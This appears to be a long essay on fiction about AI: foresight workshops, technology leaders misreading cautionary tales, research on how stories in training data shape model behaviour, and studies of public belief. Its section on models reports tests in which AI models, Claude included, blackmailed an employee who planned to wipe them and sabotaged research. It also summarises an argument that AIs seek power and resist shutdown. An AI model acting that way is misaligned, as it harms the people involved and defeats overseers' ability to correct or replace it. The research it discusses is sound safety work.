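Whoever owns the work decides who can read it. Part of what Red Team Défense wrote is secret. The rest became three books, *Ces guerres qui nous attendent* ("The Wars That Await Us"), which the French Ministry of Armed Forces lists as on sale in bookshops. The public sees only the scenarios the ministry was willing to release, and can't tell how they differ from the secret ones. Von Wendt's group immediately posted its stories online, where anybody could criticise them. Entrants to the Aguirre contest had to keep their work unpublished until the organisers were ready, and winners then had to release it within the 48 hours before the results. These rules suit a publicity campaign, but they kept outsiders from correcting mistakes before the judging.

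### What sponsors say they changed

Most organisers report what participants felt. At Stanford, the researcher Kanishk Gandhi said the exercise had helped him think about his work "in the limit", in both promising and worrying forms. Barthes and another participant, Alexander Weinstein, began discussing a project about AI, and Thickstun started planning a similar workshop for musicians. In Berlin, one man told Hermann he had never thought so positively about the future. These effects may be real, but the people who reported them had just spent a pleasant day or two with the organisers, which may have made their accounts more favourable.

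Red Team Défense had larger aims. The French Ministry of Armed Forces' *DrOID 2023* (2023) says that the programme "helped to guide innovation and strategic thinking efforts" and promises a permanent version from 2024. It doesn't name a weapon, plan or budget that changed because of a story. Secrecy could explain that, but it leaves outsiders with only the ministry's word. Other ministries' interest in copying the programme is better evidence. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Strategic agility*, France's ecology ministry wants a similar "Green Team", and the economy, culture and interior ministries have also asked about such methods. This suggests that other officials find the idea attractive, although they may know no more than the public about whether it works.

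Some scholars outside the programme have studied it. Fayet and Ferey (2023), in *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary*, see it as a sign that the ministry wanted to rethink how it prepares for war, and say that the role-playing games it uses alongside the Red Team help find blind spots in defence policy. *The French army’s Red Team program* examines the disadvantages that a genre as paradoxical as science fiction might have for an organisation that prizes efficiency.

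The political scientist Eric Sangar is more critical. In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (2025), he discusses "Chronicle of a Foretold Cultural Death", in which people retreat into "safe spheres", online communities that each have their own version of reality. The civilian authorities can do nothing, and the army steps in to reunite the country. Sangar argues that such stories teach the public to see the army as the only institution able to cope with a crisis. The first book was a bestseller, and journalists praised its plausibility, so this message has reached many people.

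This criticism applies less to "Facing the Hydra", at least in outline, because it leaves the army wondering how to fight at all. A fair test would tally who solves the problem in every published scenario. Still, the other projects lack a check like Sangar's study. The study examines what the stories convey to the public, so it can't show whether they improved the army's decisions.

The American and corporate cases are no easier to judge. The Pentagon later ran an uncrewed-ship programme called Ghost Fleet Overlord, but the name doesn't show that Singer and Cole's novel changed what the navy bought. Intel kept its product plans private, so outsiders could not see whether a story had changed one.

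The clearest result came from the AI Impacts workshop, which did not ask for literary merit. Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", the forerunner of AI 2027, for the workshop and posted it six weeks later. Many of its predictions were precise enough for Collier to check. One famous essay proves little about the method, since other participants wrote vignettes that few people remember and Kokotajlo might have written his anyway. But predictions with dates let outsiders judge the result without relying on the organisers' account.

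| Project | What the organisers or participants report | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stories for the Future, Stanford | Researchers saw their work in a new way; new collaborations began | Four scenes and the full timetable |
| Contested Futures, Berlin | Participants left hopeful and more aware of their own assumptions | Three texts and an account of the day |
| AI is Magic, Harvard | Stories about governance and everyday power | The stories that participants agreed to share |
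| Red Team Défense | Helped to guide innovation and strategy | The published scenarios, but not the secret ones or the decisions |
| Vignettes workshop, AI Impacts | Participants found the trial session fun and interesting | Dated predictions in "What 2026 Looks Like" |

The Foresight Institute, a technology charity, included a way to test its scenarios from the start. *Two new AI futures mapped out* announces two detailed futures for 2035, public forecasting questions about their main milestones, and $5,000 in prizes for comments. In one future, AI remains a controllable tool. In the other, many groups develop defensive technology and no one dominates. Forecasters can estimate now how likely each milestone is, and anyone can check later whether it happened. This tests the scenarios' accuracy, but a story might also be useful in other ways.

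### How collaborations fail

Characters often end up stating a sponsor's or an author's message. Von Wendt's group followed "Agentic Mess" with *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)*, about an AI assistant so helpful that its makers gradually lose control of it. At a crisis meeting, the safety team explains alignment to a compliance officer and cites "a seminal paper from 2019" by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The compliance officer asks the questions a beginner would ask. The chief technology officer answers "Nonsense!" and says that people love the product.

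An editor can test a speech like this by deleting it. If the plot carries on without it, the speech was there to inform the reader. The editor can also check whether the opponents get an argument that real opponents would recognise as their own. A later scene in the same story works much better. The finance chief admits to sending emails the assistant has written without always knowing who the recipients are, which shows a loss of control without anybody having to define it.

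A message is harder to spot in a story's plot than in its characters' speeches. In Sangar's example, no character needs to praise the army, because it is the only institution that succeeds. Readers can see the pattern by comparing several stories from the same sponsor, since repeated rescues by soldiers are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Technical errors get published when experts see a story too late. After "Agentic Mess" appeared, Kokotajlo pointed out that the best AI would always be in the big laboratories and that the open models of the time weren't capable enough to start the process. Von Wendt agreed, and said the group had chosen the scenario because few people had described it in detail, not because it was the most likely. That is a good reason, but readers needed to know it before they started. Another commenter recommended labelling the story as fiction from the beginning.

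Even a timely correction may be too small. Kokotajlo's main criticism of "A Friendly Face" was that it left out hacking and the way AI would speed up AI research. He suggested several paragraphs on how the assistant would do more and more of the work of improving itself. The group added a few lines of dialogue, in which the finance chief remarks that earlier versions of the assistant developed some of the technology behind the current one. Following the idea through would have meant rethinking how fast everything happens, and the story was already finished. If experts' corrections only ever change the wording, organisers probably brought them in after the important decisions had been made.

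Other stories are sound but reach few readers. *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports between 33 and 40 entries, plus about 21 stories and scripts from a writing retreat. The organisers hoped many of the retreat pieces would eventually be public, and were planning an anthology. When von Wendt's group posted "Agentic Mess" on LessWrong, it drew five comments, two from von Wendt and three from people who already took AI risk seriously. Few members of the public read that forum, so it was sensible of the group to make a video version too. Keep The Future Human addressed this problem by scoring each entry's plan for reaching an audience and offering $500 towards the cost. A sponsor with no message to spread could do the same.

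The last failure, not evaluating the workshop, is easy to miss because the report can look like one from a successful workshop, with photographs, grateful quotations and a list of next steps. The difference is that no result could have counted as a disappointment. Hermann's participant may still feel hopeful, or may have felt differently within days, and nobody can tell without asking again.

### A brief for a two-day workshop

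The brief below would suit a council deciding whether to buy software that automatically refuses every complaint about a bill, as in the story about Maureen. An organiser could adapt it for a hospital, a school or an AI laboratory.

1. Question. "Five years after the council buys this software, who is better off, who is worse off, and what has happened that nobody wanted?" The question names a decision that is still open, and it allows for a good outcome.
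2. People. Invite four writers, four technologists and four people who know the institution: a billing clerk, a councillor, a debt adviser and a resident who has disputed a bill. They work in teams of three, one of each kind. An outside checker, who has never worked for the sponsor, reads everything.
3. Pen. The writer writes. The other two can insist on correcting a factual error about the technology or the council, but can't insist on a happier ending. If they still disagree, the story goes out with a note giving both views.
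4. Rules. For everything the AI does, the team names a system that can already do it or marks it as an assumption. At least one character the team disagrees with must have a good argument. There are no rules about tone or about who wins.
5. Money. The council pays everyone the same daily rate, whatever they write. The company that sells the software pays for nothing. The sponsor's name goes on the first page of every story.
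6. Rights. Writers keep their copyright, and the council may publish the stories but not change them. If it hasn't published them within three months, the writers can do so themselves.
7. Readers. The organiser agrees beforehand with a local newspaper, a library or a radio station to carry at least one story.
8. Refusals. A writer who can't finish still gets paid and explains why. Xia, in *The AI Story Is Not Done*, describes trying every path through a story about AI, finding each ending unsatisfying and becoming unable to write it. An organiser can learn from that, and would learn nothing from a story that the writer had forced into shape.

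The timetable allows seven hours for writing and revising, compared with 40 minutes for a scene at Stanford, which Barthes found much too short. The criticism follows the AI Impacts method.

| Time | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | Everyone privately answers five questions about what the software will do | Each team reads two other teams' drafts and marks the steps it doesn't believe |
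| 9.30 | A technologist demonstrates similar software; the clerk describes an ordinary week | Reading continues |
| 10.30 | Break | Teams answer the objections and rewrite, changing the plot if necessary |
| 11.00 | Teams list who must adapt, trace the effects and work out the numbers | Rewriting continues |
| 13.00 | Lunch | Lunch |
| 14.00 | Teams choose one collision between two adaptations and a person who bears the cost | The checker goes through each story with its team |
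| 15.00 | First draft, until 18.00 | Final revision and a list of assumptions, until 16.30 |
| 16.30 | | Teams read their stories to council staff and residents |

Before the first day, the council writes down what it currently intends to do and why. Six months later, the checker asks the council what it did, whether anything in the stories affected the decision, and which official can confirm that. The participants also answer their five questions again. If money remains, an experiment can test whether the stories changed other readers' minds.

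The sponsor agrees in advance that the workshop will have failed if the council can't name anything it reconsidered, the participants' answers haven't changed, and no one outside the workshop has read a story. The checker publishes the findings either way, and the organiser sets aside a tenth of the budget at the start to pay for them.

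## How stories are misread by technology leaders and learned by AI models

Many novelists think technology companies enjoy cautionary tales but ignore the warnings, much as a council might commission a story about harmful software and then buy the software anyway. More recently, researchers have begun to worry that AI models trained on stories about murderous machines may learn to behave like those machines.

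### The Torment Nexus

In 2021 the writer and game designer Alex Blechman posted a joke on Twitter in which a science fiction author says he invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale. A technology company then announces that it has at last created "the Torment Nexus from classic sci-fi novel Don't Create The Torment Nexus". The name has become shorthand for any product that resembles something a novelist warned against.

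Charles Stross complained in a 2023 essay for Scientific American of "dystopian novels mistaken for instruction manuals". He wrote that Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars and Jeff Bezos wants giant habitats in orbit. Peter Thiel funds research into AI, longer lives and "seasteading", which means building floating settlements beyond any government's reach. Mark Zuckerberg had spent $10 billion trying to build the Metaverse, the virtual world of Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*. Stross told Nautilus that futures like those of *Snow Crash* and *The Handmaid's Tale* are achievable but "absolutely shouldn't be built".

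Much of the essay instead criticizes the books that billionaires grew up with, which Stross traces to two magazine editors, Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell Jr. Gernsback's *Amazing Stories* promoted capitalist success, frontier colonialism and a belief that technology solves everything. Campbell, who edited *Astounding* from 1937 to 1971, was racist and sexist. Stross fears that their readers absorbed these values along with the stories.

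The economics blogger Noah Smith replied to Stross in *In defense of science fiction* and pointed out that the two complaints conflict. If the billionaires learned elitism from Gernsback and Campbell, they understood the stories. Smith also found few Torment Nexuses on Stross's list, because novelists usually present Mars colonies as the mark of a successful civilisation, and long life and virtual worlds as good things. Fiction has friendly machines such as R2-D2 and WALL-E as well as the Terminator, and the people building AI say they want the friendly kind.

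Smith is right about most of the list. But the joke is about particular books, and in *Snow Crash* the virtual world is not a sign of success. It is also not very reassuring that companies want friendly machines, because the scientists in cautionary tales usually want them too.

Smith accepts that readers can mistake a warning for encouragement, and cites Michael Lewis's *Liar's Poker* as an example. Lewis wrote the book to expose the excesses of bond traders in the 1980s, but many fans asked him how to become one.

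### What Taşkale and Lepore think the leaders miss

Ali Rıza Taşkale collected more cases of technology leaders misreading fiction in Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026, also known as "The Looting of Science Fiction"). In January 2026, Musk told Pentagon leaders that he wanted "to make Star Trek real". The society in *Star Trek* has abolished money and works for the common good, but Taşkale says Musk kept only the big spaceships. Zuckerberg renamed his company Meta after the Metaverse in *Snow Crash*, a novel in which the American government has disintegrated, corporate franchises run daily life, and the hero, who delivers pizza for the Mafia, has dignity only online. Palantir, which sells surveillance tools to governments, is named after Tolkien's seeing-stones, which ruin one of their users and drive another to suicide.

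Taşkale calls this pattern "reactionary futurism", the use of science fiction's look to promote undemocratic politics. He also describes AI safety spending as money for preventing a robot uprising "that exists only in the imagination". But the danger could be real even if technology leaders misread Tolkien, and in the month his essay appeared, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

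The historian Jill Lepore is interested in how the robots in stories got so much power and who gave it to them, which the stories skip. Her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, describes a dream of government by corporate machines to which nobody has consented. In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she says technology leaders have missed Ted Chiang's point that the ruthless machine in these stories resembles their own companies. She recommends E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a woman lives in a cell where the Machine provides everything, until it breaks down and everybody dies.

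Lepore also thinks the leaders read the wrong authors. She says they like Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov and have never read Octavia Butler, Ursula K. Le Guin or Chiang. But a better reading list might not help much. Stross points out that Musk lands rockets on barges whose names come from Iain M. Banks's novels about a socialist utopia, and Zuckerberg borrowed from *Snow Crash*, which is a satire.

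The critics don't agree about what the books mean, either. Lepore groups Asimov with the libertarians of the 1950s, although she acknowledges that he differed from Heinlein. Taşkale sees Asimov's *Foundation* series as a defence of committees, archives and democratic debate, and thinks Musk misread it by casting himself as the lone visionary Hari Seldon. Yet Seldon's plan depends on a secret group of scholars who manipulate people's minds to keep history on course, which isn't obviously democratic. According to *Colonizing Mars*, from Stranger's Guide, Musk learned from science fiction to do whatever is likely to prolong civilisation, and Seldon would probably have agreed. The case that Palantir misread its source is much stronger.

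Ian Campbell (2026) says in *Summer 2026*, an editorial for *SFRA Review*, that the leaders miss the point so consistently that "it cannot be anything but deliberate". He may be right about some of them, but others may just have wanted a name that customers would remember. The difference matters to writers because a clearer warning might reach a careless reader, but not one who has understood it and doesn't care.

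### Whether a book ever caused a decision

Critics can easily show that powerful people quote novels, but to show that a novel changed what someone did, they would need some idea of what that person would have done without it. Taşkale thinks science fiction makes certain ambitions thinkable and makes grabs for power feel like common sense. He doesn't claim that it caused the projects he describes. Smith suspects that right-wing billionaires choose novels that match the politics they already have, rather than getting their politics from right-wing novels, but he admits that it is very hard to know.

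Taşkale's own cases vary a good deal in strength.

| Story | Link to a real project | What the link supports |
|---|---|---|
| *Star Trek* | Musk's speech to the Pentagon, more than 20 years after he founded SpaceX | He used the story to sell the project |
| *Snow Crash* | Zuckerberg's choice of name in 2021, seven years after Facebook bought a maker of virtual-reality headsets | He used the story to name the project |
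| *Foundation* | Musk's own account of what influenced his work at SpaceX | The book may have inspired him, but he has reason to like the comparison |
| *Blade Runner* | Musk's promise to investors, before he unveiled the Cybertruck, of something like the film | The film influenced how a product looks |
| *Neuromancer* | A 1988 proposal at the software company Autodesk to build a doorway into cyberspace within 12 months | The novel influenced a plan, and a document from the time records it |

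The Autodesk case is the best evidence because John Walker wrote the proposal before the work began. He called it a "cyberpunk initiative" and used "cyberspace", a word William Gibson had invented. But engineers elsewhere were already building virtual-reality equipment, so Autodesk might have tried something similar under another name.

In *The big idea* (2025), an essay for *The Guardian*, Sam Freedman reports that *Snow Crash* inspired the development of Google Earth, that the team behind Microsoft's Xbox had to read it, and that Bezos hired Stephenson to work for his rocket company. This is better evidence of influence than a quotation in a speech, because the book reached the people doing the work, but it doesn't show which feature of the Xbox, if any, came from the novel. Freedman is less troubled by products than by the leaders' understanding of society and politics, which he thinks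 science fiction has warped. That effect is much harder to trace to a book than a product's design is.

These critics have shown that leaders quote cautionary tales and ignore the caution. But none of them compares leaders who read a book with similar people who didn't, or finds a decision that a novel changed, so it is still unknown whether the leaders would have acted differently without the tales.

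The same standard should apply to claims about the good that fiction does. In the podcast *Critical Friends Episode 10* (Subramanian and Hartland), the hosts discuss the critic Jake Casella Brookins, who says that science fiction's claimed power to prevent a future by loudly predicting it "has consistently proven false". That is too strong, since a disaster that a story helped prevent would leave little evidence. One of Smith's readers complained that Tyler Austin Harper, an opponent of Smith who studies science fiction, thought climate novels had done no good but assumed that fiction had inspired the atom bomb. Smith also goes beyond the evidence, in the other direction, when he suggests that novels might have inspired the engineers who developed solar power.

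### Writing a thinking machine in 2026

Writers have used artificial people to discuss slavery and the abuse of workers at least since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and Charlie Jane Anders still considers such characters an excellent way to ask what a person is. But technology companies now use these stories in their hype. In October 2026, Anders asked Chiang how to write about a conscious machine without encouraging the public to think that Silicon Valley is about to build one, and he offered several options.

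1. Write about AI that fails. The story could be about how bad large language models are, or about an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible.
2. Set the story far from the present, in the distant future, an alternate past or an invented world such as Bas-Lag, the setting of several novels by China Miéville.
3. Explain the science behind the machine carefully, as writers did in the genre's Golden Age, so that readers can see it isn't a language model.

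A story about incompetent chatbots may be out of date before it is published, because AI improves faster than publishers work. The climate story should last longer, because an AI's plan could be technically brilliant and still be terrible for the people who have to live with it.

A remote setting should reduce the number of readers who ask about ChatGPT, but it won't stop companies from borrowing names from the story. Palantir took its name from Tolkien's Middle-earth, which has no computers.

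Chiang himself used the scientific approach in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, whose digital creatures must be raised for years, so a careful reader is unlikely to mistake them for chatbots. Explaining how the machine works also gives an expert something to check before publication, but it takes up pages that some readers will skip.

Chiang doesn't promise that any of this will work. He told Anders that nobody could write anything straightforward enough for Musk to understand it as intended, and that "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading". This is sensible advice for a writer who feels responsible for what Zuckerberg did with *Snow Crash*. But people who ask Anders about ChatGPT aren't necessarily bad readers. They have been hearing about chatbots for several years, and a writer can allow for that.

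A writer could ask a few early readers which thing in the story they would like to own, and what they would lose by owning it. If they want the machine but can't remember the loss, a company could easily advertise the machine without mentioning the loss. Somebody could copy the virtual world in *Snow Crash*, for example, and never mention the collapsed government. In "The Machine Stops", by contrast, the comfort is itself the danger, because people who depend on the Machine for everything die when it fails. But Tolkien also built the danger into his seeing-stones, and Palantir still named itself after them, so even this precaution can't stop a determined company.

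Anyone who has read *The Lord of the Rings* can still point out how the seeing stones harmed their users, and a writer who makes such harm memorable gives the public a ready answer to the sales pitch.

### How a model picks up a role

Ed Finn directs the centre at Arizona State University behind the Future Tense Fiction series. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) connects the leaders' misreading of fiction with fiction's effect on AI models. The models learn from stories about AI, so he believes those stories shape what AI becomes. If he is right, a cautionary tale could help produce the kind of AI it warns against even if every executive reads it correctly.

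Chiang has explained the mechanism in an argument about whether chatbots are conscious. Toohey (2026) summarises his example in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. Someone gives a language model an opening line introducing a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, and the model writes dialogue for both. If the opening line instead introduces a conversation between a helpful AI chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's part, the model writes the chatbot's part in the same way. Chiang concludes that the chatbot is a fictional character and isn't conscious.

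The example is useful whether or not he is right about consciousness. The lines a model writes for a character, whether Caesar or an AI, depend on what people have written about that kind of character. For an AI, that includes stories about HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001*.

This knowledge comes from pretraining on huge amounts of text. Companies then train the model further to play one character, a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. They can't train it for every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may act like the AI characters it learned about in pretraining.

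### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI

Researchers at Anthropic suspected this kind of relapse after a widely discussed test in 2025. They gave models access to the emails of a fictional office, which revealed that an employee named Kyle was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for what Anthropic's model Claude did. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or other training might have had a bad side effect. They prefer the third explanation, that the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and so hadn't taught Claude how to behave as an agent that can send emails. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such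 a story would.

They found some support in a related test, in which the AI had a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name was only part of the explanation.

The researchers then tried to change how the model predicted AI characters would behave. They used a model to write stories about an AI that follows the principles in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many showed the AI in everyday but difficult conversations and narrated its thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm. One set had about 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), an average of a little under 2,000 words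 per story.

When the researchers trained an experimental model on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on hopeful stories, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding the 12,000 stories to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on the constitution documents also had effects that lasted through later reinforcement learning.

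This is good evidence that stories can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that dark science fiction caused the blackmail, because the researchers never trained a model without such fiction. They say only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from these stories. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is narrower than the company's explanation, which the article quotes as "internet text that portrays AI as evil" and which could include news reports, forum arguments and safety researchers' warnings.

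Kutasov and colleagues also don't know which quality of the stories mattered. They had tried to portray a psychologically healthy AI, but any stories about a kind AI might have worked. They found some conversations more efficient than fiction. Training a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice cut its average rate of bad behaviour to about 1%, with only 3 million tokens. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in situations much like the test, reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. The researchers concluded that models learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it.

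### Four models trained on different texts

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they describe as the first controlled study of the question. They built four models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI, along with villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% new material, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

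The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added material covered situations like those in only some of the questions.

| Training text | Harmful choices on questions the added text covered | Harmful choices on other questions |
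|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped the model far more than the bad ones harmed it. They also helped on questions the added text didn't cover, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right answers.

The bad material totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as 40,000 novels. It led the model to make harmful choices six percentage points more often on the questions it covered, and no more often on the rest. A novelist therefore has little reason to worry that one bleak book will corrupt a model. A few famous characters may have more influence, because reviews, summaries and jokes keep repeating them.

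The researchers then gave all four models the same further training on many conversations and some safety examples. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples. Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model's early training includes many examples of it. When the researchers added the bad examples near the end of pretraining instead, some of the harm lasted.

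The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and they chose between written options without carrying them out. Companies also use much more elaborate training after pretraining than the experiment did. The experiment can't isolate the effect of fiction either, because the added material mixed science fiction passages and film plots with imitation research papers, news articles and lectures.

### Filtering dark stories or adding hopeful ones

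Tice and colleagues' results favour adding hopeful text over removing dark text. Doing both worked about as well as only adding hopeful text. The added examples often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so the model learns to recognise a temptation that a model trained on filtered text has hardly encountered. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of pretraining was almost as effective as adding them throughout. The method lowered the average score on ordinary tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

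Readers of the newsletter Transformer have argued about both proposals. One wanted to flood the internet with stories of benevolent AI. Another asked who would set the standard for censoring a model's training text, and pointed out that cable news might be as bad an influence as science fiction. A science fiction writer replied that the whole idea was mistaken. In this writer's view, fictional and real AIs both misbehave because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and impossible to achieve once they are switched off. The writer argued that an intelligent enough AI would work that out without reading novels.

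The writer's argument is sound for a machine that plans well towards a goal, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's results. If blackmail came only from reasoning about goals, stories about unrelated conversations shouldn't have made it rarer. Reasoning about goals and learning from stories may both contribute, and stories may matter less as models get better at planning. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

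Leaving a book out of a training set doesn't remove it from the shops, which is one answer to novelists who might object to filtering as censorship. Some novelists have also gone to court to keep AI companies from using their books. The web page that carries Anders's conversation with Chiang includes hidden tags meant to keep about 30 automated crawlers, most of them belonging to AI companies, from indexing it.

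A more serious objection is that a filter broad enough to work would also remove *AI 2027*, most research on AI safety and reports of real accidents. A model that had never seen these might be less useful to people trying to prevent the next accident. A filter aimed only at fiction would miss a lot of frightening material. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter describes how the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that the model GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve an online puzzle and lied about being a robot. Gefter calls that account "wildly misleading", but future models may still learn from it.

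Writers may also dislike being asked for hopeful stories, because of the worry, raised at the Stanford workshop, about shilling for technology companies. But nobody needs to ask them for stories to train models on, because models can write those. Models wrote Anthropic's stories and nearly 15 million documents for Tice and colleagues, who also used hundreds of thousands of stories from a team called Hyperstition in some experiments.

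Novelists who want to help anyway can still write stories with danger and suspense. Both experiments suggest that a useful character sees the advantage in doing harm, considers it, and refuses for good reasons.

The remaining objection is that whoever orders the stories decides what counts as good behaviour. Tice and colleagues admit that bad actors could use the same method to give a model their own values. Anthropic's results are open to the same objection. After training on the ethical advice, the model facing deletion reasons that it should comply because the company followed a legitimate process and its new managers have the right to different priorities. People who fear losing control of AI will find that reassuring, but a writer who has read *R.U.R.* might notice that the company also wrote the principles the model uses to judge it.

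## How to measure what a story does to public beliefs about AI

The publisher of a story about AI can easily find out how many people looked at it. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI executive, posted an essay on X telling white-collar workers to be afraid, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had 85 million views. Later that month Citrini Research posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which had 24.4 million views on X when ForkLog checked. These figures measure attention, and only roughly, because a view can mean someone just scrolled past.

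Three other outcomes matter more and are harder to measure. Understanding is whether readers can say what the author claims and why. Belief is how likely they now think the events are. Action is what they do next, such as selling shares or writing to a politician.

A story can raise one of these and lower another. Someone who finishes a good novel about a runaway AI may understand the danger better but also think it less likely, because the novel showed how many things had to go wrong. An investor may sell shares because of a scenario she considers nonsense, if she expects other investors to believe it. A writer for Gizmodo who had published a book of hypothetical scenarios told readers not to base decisions on it. Readers still said it had scared them and asked for advice.

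### Why absorbed readers argue less

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) defined it as a combination of attention, emotion and mental imagery, all focused on the story's events. They measured it by asking readers to rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", from 1 to 7.

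Their main text was "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. In the first experiment, 97 students read it and then answered questions about the world, including how often stabbings happen. The half who were more absorbed in the story thought such violence was more common than the other half did. The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and about 0.3 in two more experiments with the same story.

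In the second experiment, 69 students went back through the text and circled any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The less absorbed half circled 10.5 on average, and the more absorbed half circled four. This is the main evidence that absorbed readers argue less with a text, and Green and Appel (2024) still discuss reduced resistance to persuasion as a possible result of transportation.

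Sceptical people might both resist absorption and circle more false notes, but two of Green and Brock's other results make it less likely that absorption only reflects what readers already thought. They asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the reading, and the answers did not predict how absorbed the students became. In the fourth experiment, they gave some readers instructions that reduced absorption, and those readers' beliefs agreed less with the story. The same approach had largely failed in the second experiment, where several students told to look for difficult words became absorbed in the story's murder instead.

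Absorption in a story can help the public understand AI risk because readers have to accept unfamiliar premises for a while, such as that a machine could know what people want and have no reason to care, before they can follow the consequences. But absorption makes readers just as willing to accept a false premise. Green and Brock cite earlier research in which readers picked up false claims from a story, including the claim that mental illness is contagious. The readers who most enjoy Jeff Hewitt's story about a language model that stores everything it has read may therefore be the most misled by it.

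Labelling a story as fiction does little to stop it from changing readers' beliefs. Green and Brock told some students that an account of a murder was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story. The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were and had no consistent effect on their beliefs. In the first experiment, when asked which it was, about a third of them gave the wrong answer or didn't know. Writers should still label fiction and say when a scenario is not a prediction, but they shouldn't assume that this stops readers from treating it as one.

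Asking readers whether a scenario seemed realistic doesn't help much either, because a high score may only mean that the story was gripping. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion, and those who were more absorbed in the story found it more realistic.

### Films, labels and "killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether those fears come from films in a 2018 study, which they describe on Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about such weapons and asked which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, as a reminder, and half answered them last.

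Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. Young and Carpenter's account gives no effect sizes, but comparing two groups of 500 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, so any general effect of the reminder was probably small. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first.

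Fans choose what they watch, so they may differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with films. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because the order of the questions was random, but it appeared only among the keenest fans, who were a small part of the sample. The experiment also reminded people of films they had already seen, so it can't show how watching a film for the first time affects someone.

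In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" did not change public support for a ban, although it did seem to increase media attention. Similarly, in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that when the institute began discussing AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

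The same article states that entertainment "strongly shapes" how people see AI, but the University of Texas study it cites doesn't support so strong a claim. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Those who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world.

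Nader and colleagues did find differences between people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. The percentages below come from the counts in their paper and exclude people who took neither side.

| Belief about AI | Entertainment is realistic | Entertainment is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
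| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

Nader and colleagues describe people in the first group as "nearly 4 times more likely" to imagine an affectionate relationship. That figure is an odds ratio, and the percentages differ by a factor of 2.7. The groups differ so little on taking over the world that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five. The paper's own test gives a much lower probability, apparently because it also included people with no opinion on realism.

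None of these differences shows that films changed anyone's mind. A person who already expects to befriend an AI may find the film *Her* realistic for that reason. The survey also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to an AI that could hold a conversation.

### Tests of warnings about AI

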